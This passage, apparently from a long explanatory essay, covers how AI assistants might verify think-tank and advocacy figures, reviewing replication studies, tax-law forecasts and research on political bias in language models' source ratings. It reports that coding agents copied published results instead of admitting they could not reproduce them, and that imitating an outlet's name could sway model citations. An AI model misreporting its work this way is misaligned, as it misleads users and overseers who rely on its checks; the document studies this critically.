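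Al Jazeera's contribution to the 57 percent is hard to work out. FDD writes that models cited Al Jazeera 52 percent of the time across all questions, for a total of 228 citations. But 180 questions put to three systems should produce about 540 responses, and 52 percent of 540 is 281. The 52 and 57 percent figures are therefore probably calculated from different totals. FDD has put its data in a public database, so an assistant could remove Al Jazeera and recount.

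NPR compared chatbots with search engines. The search engines more often failed to challenge false stories, even though a page of results passed if just one relevant link avoided repeating the falsehood. The AI tools cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at rates largely similar to those in search results. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than ordinary links. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, which is fair, since NPR and NewsGuard based every question on a known falsehood.

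Both results can be true, so a model asked whether chatbots spread foreign propaganda should say that they often link to state-aligned outlets when discussing these conflicts but usually reject specific false stories.

### How well AI agents reproduce research

To compare humans and AI at this work, the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published studies, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which worked without AI, with AI assistance, or by giving an AI minimal guidance. Its working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), reports that the human-only teams found the most major errors and the AI-led teams the fewest. AI-led teams also did worse at robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under other reasonable assumptions, trailing the other teams by 25 percentage points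 in proposing good checks and by 33 points in carrying them out. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) have since published the study in a journal as *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. The AI systems it tested are now old, since the working paper dates from January 2025.

Newer systems are far better at the mechanical part. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on 221 tasks, giving them the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, got 93 percent of the tasks right and fully reproduced 78 percent of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, got 62 percent right and fully reproduced 36 percent. In 2024, the best agent scored 19 percent on the hardest level of a similar benchmark. Newer models have since replaced both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

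These were favorable conditions, because the researchers used only papers whose materials worked, apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Many figures from advocacy organizations come with neither data nor code. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tested agents on the longer job of finding new data and using it to test a published claim. The agents designed and ran the analysis well but struggled to find the data. The Texas dispute is similar, because the arithmetic is easy once the assistant has found the right state records and understood their categories.

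Both agents recognized all ten impossible tasks when they had only the research materials. When the researchers also gave them the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63 percent and Codex's to 90 percent, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not reproduce it. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that subtle changes in a prompt could push agents to look for an analysis that matched the published result.

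An assistant that finds a figure by searching has already seen the answer it is supposed to test. A developer could reduce this problem by giving the data and the question to a second model that has not seen the figure, then comparing the results.

### Private data and modelling choices

Some figures rest on confidential payroll records or a survey the organization will not release. An assistant can still do partial checks, such as testing whether the published totals agree with one another, as with FDD's Al Jazeera count. If those checks are not enough to verify the figure, it should say so and rely on what it knows about the source. An organization may have promised its respondents privacy, so refusing to release data does not prove error. But an assistant that gave unchecked figures as much weight as checked ones would remove much of the incentive to publish data.

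Other figures depend on choices that no dataset settles. An assistant could rerun both job-loss models perfectly and get 60,000 from one and 540,000 from the other. To decide between their elasticities, it would have to judge a large body of research in which capable economists make different choices, sometimes perhaps for ideological reasons.

Even so, a check narrows the disagreement to how employers respond to higher wages. The assistant can then look for studies of that response, or give the result for several values of the elasticity. With 12 million affected workers and an average raise of 25 percent, each 0.01 increase in the elasticity means 30,000 more lost jobs. A user can apply that rule to any estimate, including one from a study neither organization mentions.

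### Time, money and the assistant's own mistakes

A developer could check in advance the few hundred figures people ask about most, since few users will wait half an hour for an answer about the minimum wage. If a careful check costs $50 and 10,000 people ask about the figure, that is half a cent per answer. The developer would have to repeat the check when new data appear, which has happened several times in Texas. For less common questions, the assistant could at least find the original report and see what it counts, which would be enough to show that FDD and NPR measured different things.

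A more serious objection is that the assistant can make mistakes when it checks. Suppose that 20 of every 100 figures are wrong, and that a check catches 18 of them but also wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones. Nearly a third of the assistant's 26 rejections are then mistakes. If a second check with the same error rates has to agree before the assistant rejects a figure, only about 5 percent of rejections are mistakes. This holds only if the two checks err independently, and the same model run twice may misread the same column both times.

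Showing the reader the calculation helps more than only saying that the assistant checked Cato's figure. In the Texas case, a reader who doubts the figure of 154 missing convictions can see the four numbers used to calculate it and test the result by replacing any of them.

An assistant could also calculate everything correctly and still be unfair in choosing what to check. Suppose a fifth of the Institute's figures and a fifth of the Alliance's are wrong. An assistant that distrusts the Institute might check 80 of its figures and only 20 of the Alliance's, and find 16 errors in the Institute's figures and 4 in the Alliance's. The Institute would seem four times as careless, though the two are equally accurate. To avoid this, the assistant should choose figures by a rule that ignores who published them, check both sides' figures equally thoroughly, and report errors as a share of the figures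 it checked.

### When the official number is in dispute

Checking a figure often ends with comparing it to government data, which can also be disputed. On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. He then nominated E. J. Antoni, the chief economist at the Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau's figures, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination in September.

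That same month, the bureau's preliminary annual revision removed 911,000 jobs from its total for March 2025. Such revisions are routine. The monthly figures come from a survey of employers, some of whom reply late, and once a year the bureau compares them with a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance tax records. The 911,000 jobs were only about 0.6 percent of total employment, but they were roughly half of the growth the bureau had reported for the year. The original data were therefore accurate enough for estimating total employment but badly off on job growth.

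An assistant should check official figures the same way it checks anyone else's. Because the bureau publishes its methods and past revisions, the assistant can tell users how much first estimates are usually revised. It can also compare the survey with tax records or private payroll data. The dismissal is a reason to watch for unexplained changes in the bureau's methods, but it does not show that any particular figure is false.

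A dispute is harder to resolve when both sides rely on the same official records. Cato and CIS both depend on Texas and the federal government to classify people correctly, but Cato points out that Homeland Security misidentified at least 228 US citizens as illegal immigrants in one Texas county between 2005 and 2017. An assistant could reproduce both organizations' calculations exactly and still miss such errors.

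## Does an organization's ideology predict errors in its figures?

An assistant that discounts the Open Enterprise Institute's figures because of its politics will give better answers only if organizations with those politics make more or larger errors than others. Some researchers have counted the scientific papers that think tanks cite. Others have studied how people with different views analyze the same data, and a few have compared forecasts with later evidence. Only the last method measures error directly, and there are few good comparisons of that kind.

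### What think tanks cite

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, matched 191,118 documents from 121 ideological American think tanks to a database of scientific papers. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as documents from right-leaning ones. Left-leaning think tanks cited more in all 23 scientific fields and all 17 policy areas in the study. The gap was smaller in Congress, where documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees.

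The fivefold figure comes from a logistic regression, which compares odds, so the gap in percentages may be smaller. For example, if 40 percent of left-leaning documents and 11 percent of right-leaning ones cited science, the odds would differ by a factor of more than five, but the percentages would differ by a factor of less than four.

The two sides also cite mostly different papers. Only 5 to 6 percent of the cited papers had citations from both sides, compared with the 12 to 13 percent expected if politics made no difference. Many papers had only one citation, so both sides could not have cited them. But even among papers that think tanks had cited at least twice, only 20.5 percent had citations from both sides, compared with an expected 50.6 percent.

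As an example, the researchers use two papers on the minimum wage, one from the Urban Institute, which they class as left of center, and one from the Employment Policies Institute, which they class as right of center. Together the papers cite 62 scientific papers, only one of which appears in both. The Urban Institute cites several on how the minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cites almost nothing except research on employment and labor supply. Both papers could be accurate. A user who asks how many jobs a minimum wage increase would eliminate might even find more of the relevant research in the Employment Policies Institute's paper, although the institute opposes the increase.

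A citation shows where a claim came from, but the organization may have misread the source or put a wrong number into its own calculation. Both invented job-loss reports count 8 million workers who would not get a raise, and more citations would not correct that error. But an analyst who counts jobs in state payroll records may have no reason to cite a scientific paper.

Even if documents that cite science are more accurate, the two sides could be almost equally accurate overall. Suppose figures are right 85 percent of the time in documents that cite science and 80 percent of the time in documents that don't. With the invented shares above, figures would be right 82.0 percent of the time in left-leaning documents and 80.6 percent of the time in right-leaning ones.

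Left- and right-leaning think tanks both draw heavily on prominent research, and they differ less in the prominence of the papers they cite than in the number of citations. Among papers cited only by left-leaning think tanks, 44 percent were in the top 5 percent of their field and year by scientific citations, compared with 38 percent of papers cited only by right-leaning ones. Furnas and colleagues suggest that American scientists, who are mostly Democrats, may study the left's favorite subjects more often, which would give left-leaning organizations more to cite.

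The study's funders include two progressive organizations, the think tank Data for Progress and Tides Advocacy, along with the Alfred P. Sloan and Peter G. Peterson foundations. An assistant that discounts research because of its funders would have to discount this finding too, since it reflects well on the left. The researchers have published their data and code, so skeptics can check the finding.

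In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) looked at the papers that both parties cite. These made up 6.7 percent of the total, about half the share expected by chance. They were common in work on taxation, health care costs and drug prices, and rare in work on environmental governance, race, gender and inequality. They averaged 63 times as many scientific citations as a typical paper in their field, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one party cited.

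On a disputed question, an assistant could start from papers that both sides cite, since neither side can easily dismiss research it has cited. But Furnas and Wang warn that the parties may interpret the same paper differently. Where the sides cite few of the same papers, this approach would also leave out most of the research.

### Whether researchers' politics affect their results

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams analyzed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Beforehand, the researchers said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams then estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

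The raw averages differed only slightly. On the study's scale, where a positive number means that immigration increases support, pro-immigration teams averaged 0.014, moderate teams −0.008 and anti-immigration teams −0.019. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.033. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, statistical skills, experience and size, the gap grew to 0.085, which is enough to move an estimate from the 16th percentile of all the results to the 63rd.

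Five design choices accounted for about two thirds of the adjusted gap. For example, a team could measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net migration per year, and could use every country in the survey or only some. No single choice mattered much, but only anti-immigration teams used certain combinations that gave strongly negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most positive results. Other participants also scored each team's design without knowing whose it was. On average, they gave moderate teams the highest scores and pro-immigration teams the lowest.

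Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. They traced the result to how Borjas and Breznau coded the teams' disciplines. The adjustment for discipline compares teams only with others in the same category, so a team that is alone in its category cannot affect the estimate of ideology's influence. Four teams were alone in their categories, and their 80 estimates went against the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to bring these teams back in, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from an earlier paper that Breznau co-wrote using the same data.

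A blog post about the dispute, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes more of the critique. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models, and only Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants showed a significant effect. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 models of their own and found an effect in 88 percent of them, using a looser significance threshold than usual (p < 0.10). Each pair of researchers chose which models to include, so each could point to a large set that supported its view.

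In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error false and stand by their conclusions. In a second version, they add that their critics have rechecked more than ten studies and declared all of them unreliable, which suggests that the critics may be biased. That record justifies some caution about the critics, but people who recheck studies probably choose ones that already look doubtful. It also doesn't affect whether the four teams belong in the analysis.

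*The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, makes fun of the reply's significance thresholds, which had loosened to p < 0.20 in one table. But it also argues that a result can be evidence about the direction of an effect without passing any threshold, as long as nobody has selected it from among others. The two sides in this dispute disagree about selection.

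Neither side disputes that the teams got very different answers from the same data. Whether politics explains any of the difference is unsettled. The raw gap is small, and the larger one depends on how an analyst sorts a few teams into disciplines. But only nine teams were anti-immigration, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

As with Guttmacher's abortion counts, it is also unclear which answer the pro-immigration researchers would have wanted. A commenter on the blog post about the critique points out that some libertarians favor immigration partly because they expect it to reduce support for the welfare state.

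The participants were researchers in a low-stakes experiment, and they weren't doing the work for think tanks. Think tank staff have often chosen an employer whose views they share, and a manager may decide which results to publish. Ideology could easily have a larger effect at think tanks, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

An assistant that analyzes data itself may be less sensitive to this kind of pressure. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), AI agents analyzed the data from the same experiment, and giving them an anti-immigration prior barely changed their estimates. The paper contrasts this with a reported shift in human researchers' results toward their own ideology, but that comparison relies on Borjas and Breznau's disputed finding.

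### Forecasts of the 2017 tax law

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 offers a more direct test, because organizations with different politics published forecasts of the same law. It cut the top federal tax rate on corporate profits from 35 to 21 percent and temporarily let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately (full expensing). It also cut individual income taxes, with most of those cuts set to expire at the end of 2025.

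The Tax Foundation predicted that the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act would raise gross domestic product (GDP) by 1.7 percent in the long run. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected an increase of 0.6 percent in 2027, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What were the economic effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act?* The Tax Policy Center, a joint venture of the Urban Institute and Brookings, had predicted little effect by 2027. Robert Barro, a conservative economist, and Jason Furman, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, jointly predicted a long-run increase of 0.9 percent.

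Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick (2024), in *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History*, later estimated that the law's business provisions would raise GDP by about 0.9 percent in the long run. They fitted an economic model to what firms did in the first two years, assumed that full expensing would be permanent, and left out the effect of larger deficits on interest rates.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reports in *Economic Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* (2025) that the model's increase in corporate capital would have fallen from 6.4 percent to about 3.5 percent if full expensing had expired on schedule. If the gain in GDP shrank in proportion, it would be about 0.5 percent. The report also concludes that the research as a whole does not demonstrate any significant effect on the economy.

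The table shows how far each forecast would be from the truth under these three views, in percentage points of GDP.

| Forecast | Error if the true effect is 0 | Error if it is 0.5% | Error if it is 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax Foundation: 1.7% | +1.7 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Barro and Furman: 0.9% | +0.9 | +0.4 | 0 |
| CBO: 0.6% | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Tax Policy Center: about 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

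The Tax Foundation's forecasts are the furthest off in the first two columns. In the last column, the Tax Policy Center's forecast is slightly further off than the Tax Foundation's, in the opposite direction. These comparisons are rough because some forecasts are for 2027 and others for the long run, and because Chodorow-Reich and colleagues did not include the individual tax cuts.

The law's effect on investment is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues' underlying study implies that the law raised corporate investment by about 10.2 percent. The Congressional Research Service objects that investment in equipment and structures grew by only 6.1 percent from 2017 to 2019, so an effect that large would mean investment would have fallen by 4.1 percent without the law. It prefers an estimate of 4.5 percent or less. Chodorow-Reich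 and colleagues reply, in effect, that such a fall was possible. Investment rates did drop at S corporations, a type of company that got a smaller tax cut, and rising interest rates and trade disruptions could have reduced investment elsewhere.

The long-run forecasts may never get a proper test. Nine months after the law passed, the Tax Foundation reasonably argued in testimony that it was too early to judge long-run effects. Then the pandemic arrived in 2020, and the Tax Policy Center now says economists will probably never be able to separate the law's long-term effects from everything else. In 2025 Congress also made full expensing permanent and extended most of the expiring individual tax cuts, so the law the forecasters modeled is no longer in place.

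### Where the large forecasts came from

The largest known error came from a government body, President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, which predicted that the corporate tax cuts would raise wages by $4,000 to $9,000. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate the long-run gain at about $750. The Tax Foundation was much closer, forecasting a 1.5 percent increase, or roughly $1,150 on average pay of $77,000. An assistant that discounted think tanks and trusted official bodies would have favored the less accurate forecast.

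A reader could have doubted the White House figure in 2017, before any results were in. Furman pointed out that it implied workers would gain 275 to 550 percent of what the corporate tax cut would cost the government. Furman was a Democrat criticizing a Republican forecast, but anyone could check his arithmetic.

The Tax Foundation's high growth forecast can also be traced to its model's assumptions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the model assumes that investors will supply any amount of capital without demanding a higher return, so interest rates don't rise when companies invest more. It also assumes that government borrowing doesn't crowd out private investment. Other forecasters included one or both effects and usually predicted less growth. Even so, no forecast in the comparison, including the Tax Foundation's, showed the law paying for itself.

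Nonpartisan forecasters face the same choice of models. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation recently used three models to estimate how much extending the individual tax cuts would raise output, and got 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 percent. The choice of model alone can therefore change an estimate by a factor of more than three. An organization that wants a high number can get one without making a mistake if it chooses a respectable model that tends to produce high numbers.

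### Forecasters who mark their own work

Organizations on both sides have judged the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act in ways that fit their earlier views. The Heritage Foundation's *An Economic History of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* (Michel, 2021) reported that business investment in 2018 beat predictions and that annual wages were about $1,400 above trend. Heritage had supported the law, but the paper assessed it in retrospect, so it can't be scored as a forecast. The Tax Policy Center says the evidence supports the modest short-run boost that most analysts had expected.

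The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the tax law raised wages. The average wage rose slightly, and the median fell. It also attributed about half of the acceleration in growth from 2017 to 2018 to a separate increase in government spending. Anyone comparing growth with an earlier trend would need to subtract the effect of that spending before crediting the tax law with the difference.

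The Institute for Policy Innovation, a free-market think tank, used corporate tax revenue to argue that the tax cut "overperformed". CBO had predicted revenue of $389 billion for 2022 without the tax cut and $353 billion with it, but the institute expected the actual total to reach $454 billion. CBO's forecast was too low, but it depended on predictions about both the economy and the tax cut's effects, and either could have been wrong.

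Chodorow-Reich and colleagues think the economy is the more likely explanation. CBO had expected corporate profits to shrink as a share of GDP between 2018 and 2022, but the share grew, and by 2022 it was about a third higher than expected. Raising $353 billion by a third gives $471 billion, which would more than explain the gap. The law may have contributed, though, because it could have encouraged multinational companies to report more of their profits in the United States.

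A forecast on the left had a similar problem. In January 2009, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, economists on President-elect Obama's team, predicted that unemployment would peak at about 8 percent with a stimulus package and about 9 percent without one. Bernstein had come from the Economic Policy Institute. Congress passed a stimulus, and unemployment reached 10 percent. The recession was already worse than the forecasters knew, so the 10 percent figure is much better evidence that they misjudged the economy than that they misjudged the stimulus. Critics nonetheless treated it as proof that the stimulus had failed.

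An assistant that tracks the accuracy of organizations' forecasts should therefore compare predicted effects with later estimates of those effects wherever it can. Comparing headline forecasts with headline outcomes will mostly measure which organizations were lucky about the economy.

### Expert reviews of think-tank reports

Expert reviews can cover many more reports than checks of forecasts can, because reviewers don't have to wait for an outcome. The National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder runs the best-known review program in American education. It asks academics to review reports from think tanks and other groups, and the reviews are often harsh. Many of the reports come from organizations that favor charter schools or private-school vouchers, although the center has also reviewed work from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

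The center is itself generally skeptical of market-based school reforms. Its reviews have received money from the Great Lakes Center for Education Research and Practice, a group supported by teachers' unions, which oppose vouchers. By the standard applied to everyone else, the center is an interested party when it reviews a voucher study.

The center's reviews can still be right, and they usually give specific reasons that an assistant can check, such as a missing comparison group. But the number of negative reviews is a poor measure of which side makes more errors, because the center chooses which reports to review.

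### Whether funders shape findings

The best evidence on funding comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review combined studies comparing industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that a product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. On most standard checks for bias, they did no worse than other studies.

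A sponsor can influence a result before the research begins, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. It can also leave unfavorable results unpublished, as the invented Institute did with seven of its ten studies.

These numbers do not carry over directly to think tanks. Drug trials answer fairly standardized questions, so researchers can compare hundreds of them, while think tanks publish everything from budget forecasts to opinion pieces. The evidence on think tanks is mostly individual cases, such as the US aid agency that withheld its study of programs in South Africa until a conclusion was removed. Cases like this show that funders sometimes interfere, but not how often.

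It is also hard to tell whether funding influences findings. A restaurant chain may give money to the Institute because the Institute already opposes wage rises, in which case the money did not change anyone's findings. This matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but less for deciding how far to trust a figure, because a link between funding and favorable results is useful for prediction whatever caused it.

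### What a discount could rest on

No good evidence supports a general discount on figures from either side. The citation studies measure citation habits rather than errors, and the immigration experiment is disputed. The tax forecasts concern one law that the right supported, so they could reveal optimism on the right but hardly any on the left. Testing the left the same way would require scored forecasts for laws it supported.

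Discounting sources by political side would also penalize economists whose findings go against their own side. Gale, Hoopes and Pomerleau (2024) concluded in *Sweeping Changes and an Uncertain Legacy* that the 2017 tax law's effects on GDP and median wages seemed "modest at best". Pomerleau works at the conservative American Enterprise Institute and used to work at the Tax Foundation, so an assistant that discounted every conservative economist's work on taxes would discount this conclusion too. The conclusion arguably deserves extra weight because of his background.

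There is limited but usable evidence about particular organizations. The Tax Foundation's 2017 forecast gives some reason to expect its long-run growth estimates for tax cuts to be too high, but one forecast justifies only a small correction. It gives no reason to doubt the foundation's tables of state sales tax rates. An assistant could do better by checking whether a new estimate makes the same assumption about interest rates as the 2017 forecast. If the foundation had changed its model, a correction based on the old one would be out of date. The same check applies to a left-leaning group that assumes a spending program will not raise interest rates.

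The type of claim probably predicts errors better than the organization's politics does. An organization has the most room to steer a result when it predicts the long-run effects of a policy it campaigns for, because it must choose a model and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. It has much less room when it counts something in public records, although the Texas homicide dispute shows that definitions can still affect the count. This reasoning is based on how the figures are made, and nobody has measured the difference in error rates between the two.

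A researcher could test whether ideology predicts errors by drawing figures at random from left- and right-leaning organizations, grouping them by type of claim, and having people check them without knowing who published them. If one side's figures were wrong 20 percent of the time and the other's 30 percent, the study would need about 300 figures from each side to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At the $50 per check assumed earlier, that would cost about $30,000. The study would miss figures that an organization never published, but it would give developers a measured error rate to base a discount on.

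## Can language models tell which sources deserve trust?

Nobody has measured how often each think tank publishes wrong figures, so a developer who wants an assistant to give some think tanks less weight may have to rely on the model's own ratings of them. *AI Models Rate 'Right' Think Tanks Lower* (Pinto, Gailes and Chew, 2025), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), collected ratings of 26 prominent American think tanks on 12 criteria from the flagship models of five companies. Center-left think tanks averaged 3.9 out of 5, left-leaning and center-right ones both averaged 3.4, and right-leaning ones averaged 2.8. The gap between center-left and right-leaning think tanks was largest on objectivity (3.4 against 1.8), followed by research quality (4.4 against 3.0) and moral integrity (3.8 against 2.8).

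The averages look like the result of two preferences of about equal size, one for think tanks left of center and one for moderate think tanks. Think tanks left of center scored about half a point more than their counterparts on the right (3.9 against 3.4 for the moderate ones, 3.4 against 2.8 for the others). On each side, the moderate think tanks also scored about half a point more than the rest, which a preference for the left alone would not explain. The 1.1-point gap that AEI emphasizes, between the moderate think tanks on the left and the less moderate ones on the right, is the sum of the two differences.

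### Bias or quality

Pinto and colleagues interpret the scores as bias. Because the five companies' models rated the think tanks similarly, the researchers attribute the bias to the models' underlying behavior and not to one company's decisions, user data or web searches. They warn that writers, committees and donors who consult the models could entrench the bias by citing and funding the favored organizations. The American Spectator's *Artificial Intelligence Requires Human Understanding* suggests that the bias might arise because models learn from past writing and the center-left has dominated intellectual life.

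The scores may instead reflect the quality of the think tanks' work. In a one-sentence blog post, *Sometimes, it's right on front of your eyes*, New York University tax professor Shaviro (2025) accused the AEI team of failing to apply Occam's razor. Shaviro presumably meant that right-leaning think tanks get lower scores because their work is worse.

AEI has a stake in this dispute. *Color Me Shocked* (2025), a post by the conservative campaign organization MRC Free Speech America, reports that AEI was in the right-leaning group and that OpenAI's model brought up critics' concerns about AEI's donors. AllSides' *American Enterprise Institute Media Bias* records a gift of nearly $2 million in 2024 from DonorsTrust, a fund that works with conservative and libertarian donors. AEI's stake gives little reason to doubt the scores, since anyone can put the same questions to the models, but it is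 a reason to want more evidence before accepting AEI's explanation of them.

Agreement among the models doesn't show that right-leaning think tanks do worse work, because models that had absorbed the same prejudice from similar training data would also agree. In an early audit, *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2024) had eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate the credibility of news outlets. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.81 with one another, but only 0.59 with those of human experts. Averaging the ratings of many such models would remove their individual errors but leave the shared ones. By a standard correction for this kind of noise, averaging could raise the correlation with the experts to at most about 0.59/√0.81, or 0.66.

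Yang and Menczer also found a liberal bias in the models' ratings of American outlets. When they assigned a model a partisan identity, its ratings shifted strongly toward that side. Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they lacked information, while smaller ones were more likely to make something up.

Outside evidence about think tanks gives each explanation some support. Left-leaning think tanks cite science more often, which is consistent with the gap in research quality. But CEEP ranked AEI highly for expertise in education policy, whereas the models gave right-leaning think tanks low scores. Neither the citation rates nor the ranking measures how often think tanks make errors.

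### A test that could decide between them

The blind check of randomly drawn figures proposed earlier could also settle this question, if it covered 30 figures from each of the 26 think tanks. Researchers could then fit the equation

rating = a + b × accuracy + c × R

where accuracy is the share of an organization's figures that hold up, and R is 1 for a right-leaning organization and 0 for a left-leaning one. If c is close to zero, equally accurate organizations get equal ratings, as the quality explanation predicts. If c is well below zero, the models mark down right-leaning organizations for something other than accuracy.

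Suppose that 80 percent of figures from organizations on the left and 75 percent of those from organizations on the right are accurate. Suppose also that among organizations on the same side, an extra 10 percentage points of accuracy goes with a rating 0.5 points higher. If the left were rated 0.6 points higher than the right on average, the difference in accuracy would explain 0.25 points of that gap, and something else, such as bias, would have to explain the other 0.35.

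Checking thirty figures per organization would measure its accuracy only to within about 7 percentage points. This error would make the link between accuracy and ratings look weaker than it is. If right-leaning organizations were less accurate, the models would then look more biased than they are, so researchers would have to correct for the error or check more figures. At the $50 per check assumed earlier, the 780 checks would cost $39,000.

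The test would not apply to ratings of moral integrity and would apply only partly to ratings of objectivity, which may reflect slant more than reliability.

The ratings a model gives sources can also be a poor guide to how it uses them. Khan and colleagues asked models directly which sources they preferred, then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices among articles. The two rankings were similar for some models and very different for others. An assistant that gives the Heritage Foundation a low score might still repeat its figures, so researchers also need to test which sources models choose.

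### The name and the text

Khan and colleagues also ran their news test, described earlier, with the outlets' names hidden. The models still tended to pass over the right-leaning stories, and showing the names strengthened this tendency.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, measured the effect on citations. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events of 2024, each with one short passage from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and asked for an answer with citations. Their index is

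(left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

and it ranged from 5 percent for the least lopsided model to 10.6 percent for the most. At 10.6 percent, a model cites left-leaning outlets about 55 times for every 45 citations of right-leaning ones.

That lean is consistent but modest. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* found that real AI search systems cited left-leaning outlets more than ten times as often as right-leaning ones. If Dai and colleagues' result carries over, the model's choice between two equally relevant pages explains only a small part of that gap, and most of it would have to come from which pages the search returns. Dai and colleagues also tested six conventional retrieval methods, and none leaned by more than 3 percent in either direction.

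Most of the models' lean disappeared when Dai and colleagues removed the outlets' names, and it almost completely reversed when they swapped the names. The models seem much better at recalling an outlet's reputation than at detecting slant in a text. GPT-4o identified an outlet's political side 99.8 percent of the time from its name and 64 percent of the time from the passage alone, where guessing would give 50 percent.

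A source's text also has some influence on how models rate it. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared three models' ratings of news sites with those of the rating services NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and found that the models associated credibility with particular features of language. A model that judges this way could rate a campaign group as more credible because it writes like a research institute.

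Judging a source by its name is sometimes reasonable. Khan and colleagues found that models chose a paper labeled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when it was about health, but only 19 percent when it was about computer vision. That difference is sensible, and a model might likewise learn to trust the Tax Foundation more on state tax rates than on growth forecasts. It made less sense that models treated "established in" a certain year and the equivalent number of "years old" as different levels of prestige. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether models should prefer some sources over others.

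Asking a model to be fair does not remove the effect. Khan and colleagues' instruction not to be biased sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist stories. Dai and colleagues tried two instructions, one asking for unbiased citations and one asking the model to analyze each document's possible bias first, and the lean grew in nearly all cases. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more successful method, in which software searches for a prompt that lowers a measured bias score. A developer who writes an instruction by hand therefore has to measure its results before relying on it.

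Hiding every source's name would remove most of the lean, but Dai and colleagues reject this because names also help a model avoid unreliable sites. An assistant could get some of both benefits by using two copies of the model to assess an advocacy organization's figure. The first would check the calculation without seeing who published it, and the second would see the name and consider what that publisher might have left out.

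Names are also easy to imitate. Dai and colleagues warn that someone could get right-leaning material cited more often by publishing it under a left-leaning outlet's name. One model in Khan and colleagues' tests preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name but only 53 percent under its social media handle, so the model apparently did not connect the handle to the organization. The Economic Policy Institute and the Employment Policies Institute would make a good test for a newer model because both are known as EPI.

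### A weak source that says it twice

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented sources so that models could not rely on real reputations. They gave 13 models two tables about an invented person, building or company. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and each carried a source's name. The researchers measured how much the names changed the probability of each answer.

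The models trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both groups of individuals. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers let them answer that the question couldn't be settled, most still usually picked a side, although the tables gave them no good basis for choosing.

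Trusting government sources first is a reasonable default, but it would have misled an assistant about the number of abortions and the 2017 tax law's effect on wages, where the Guttmacher Institute and the Tax Foundation had better figures. Schuster and colleagues did not include think tanks in their study, so it is unclear whether a model would treat an "institute" more like an agency or more like a person with an opinion.

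The models' ranking of sources broke down when a weak source appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues paired a table from a government agency with a conflicting version from social media users, which they presented in three ways.

| How the model saw the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30 percentage points |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 percentage points |
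| Two users, both named on a single table | 6 percentage points |

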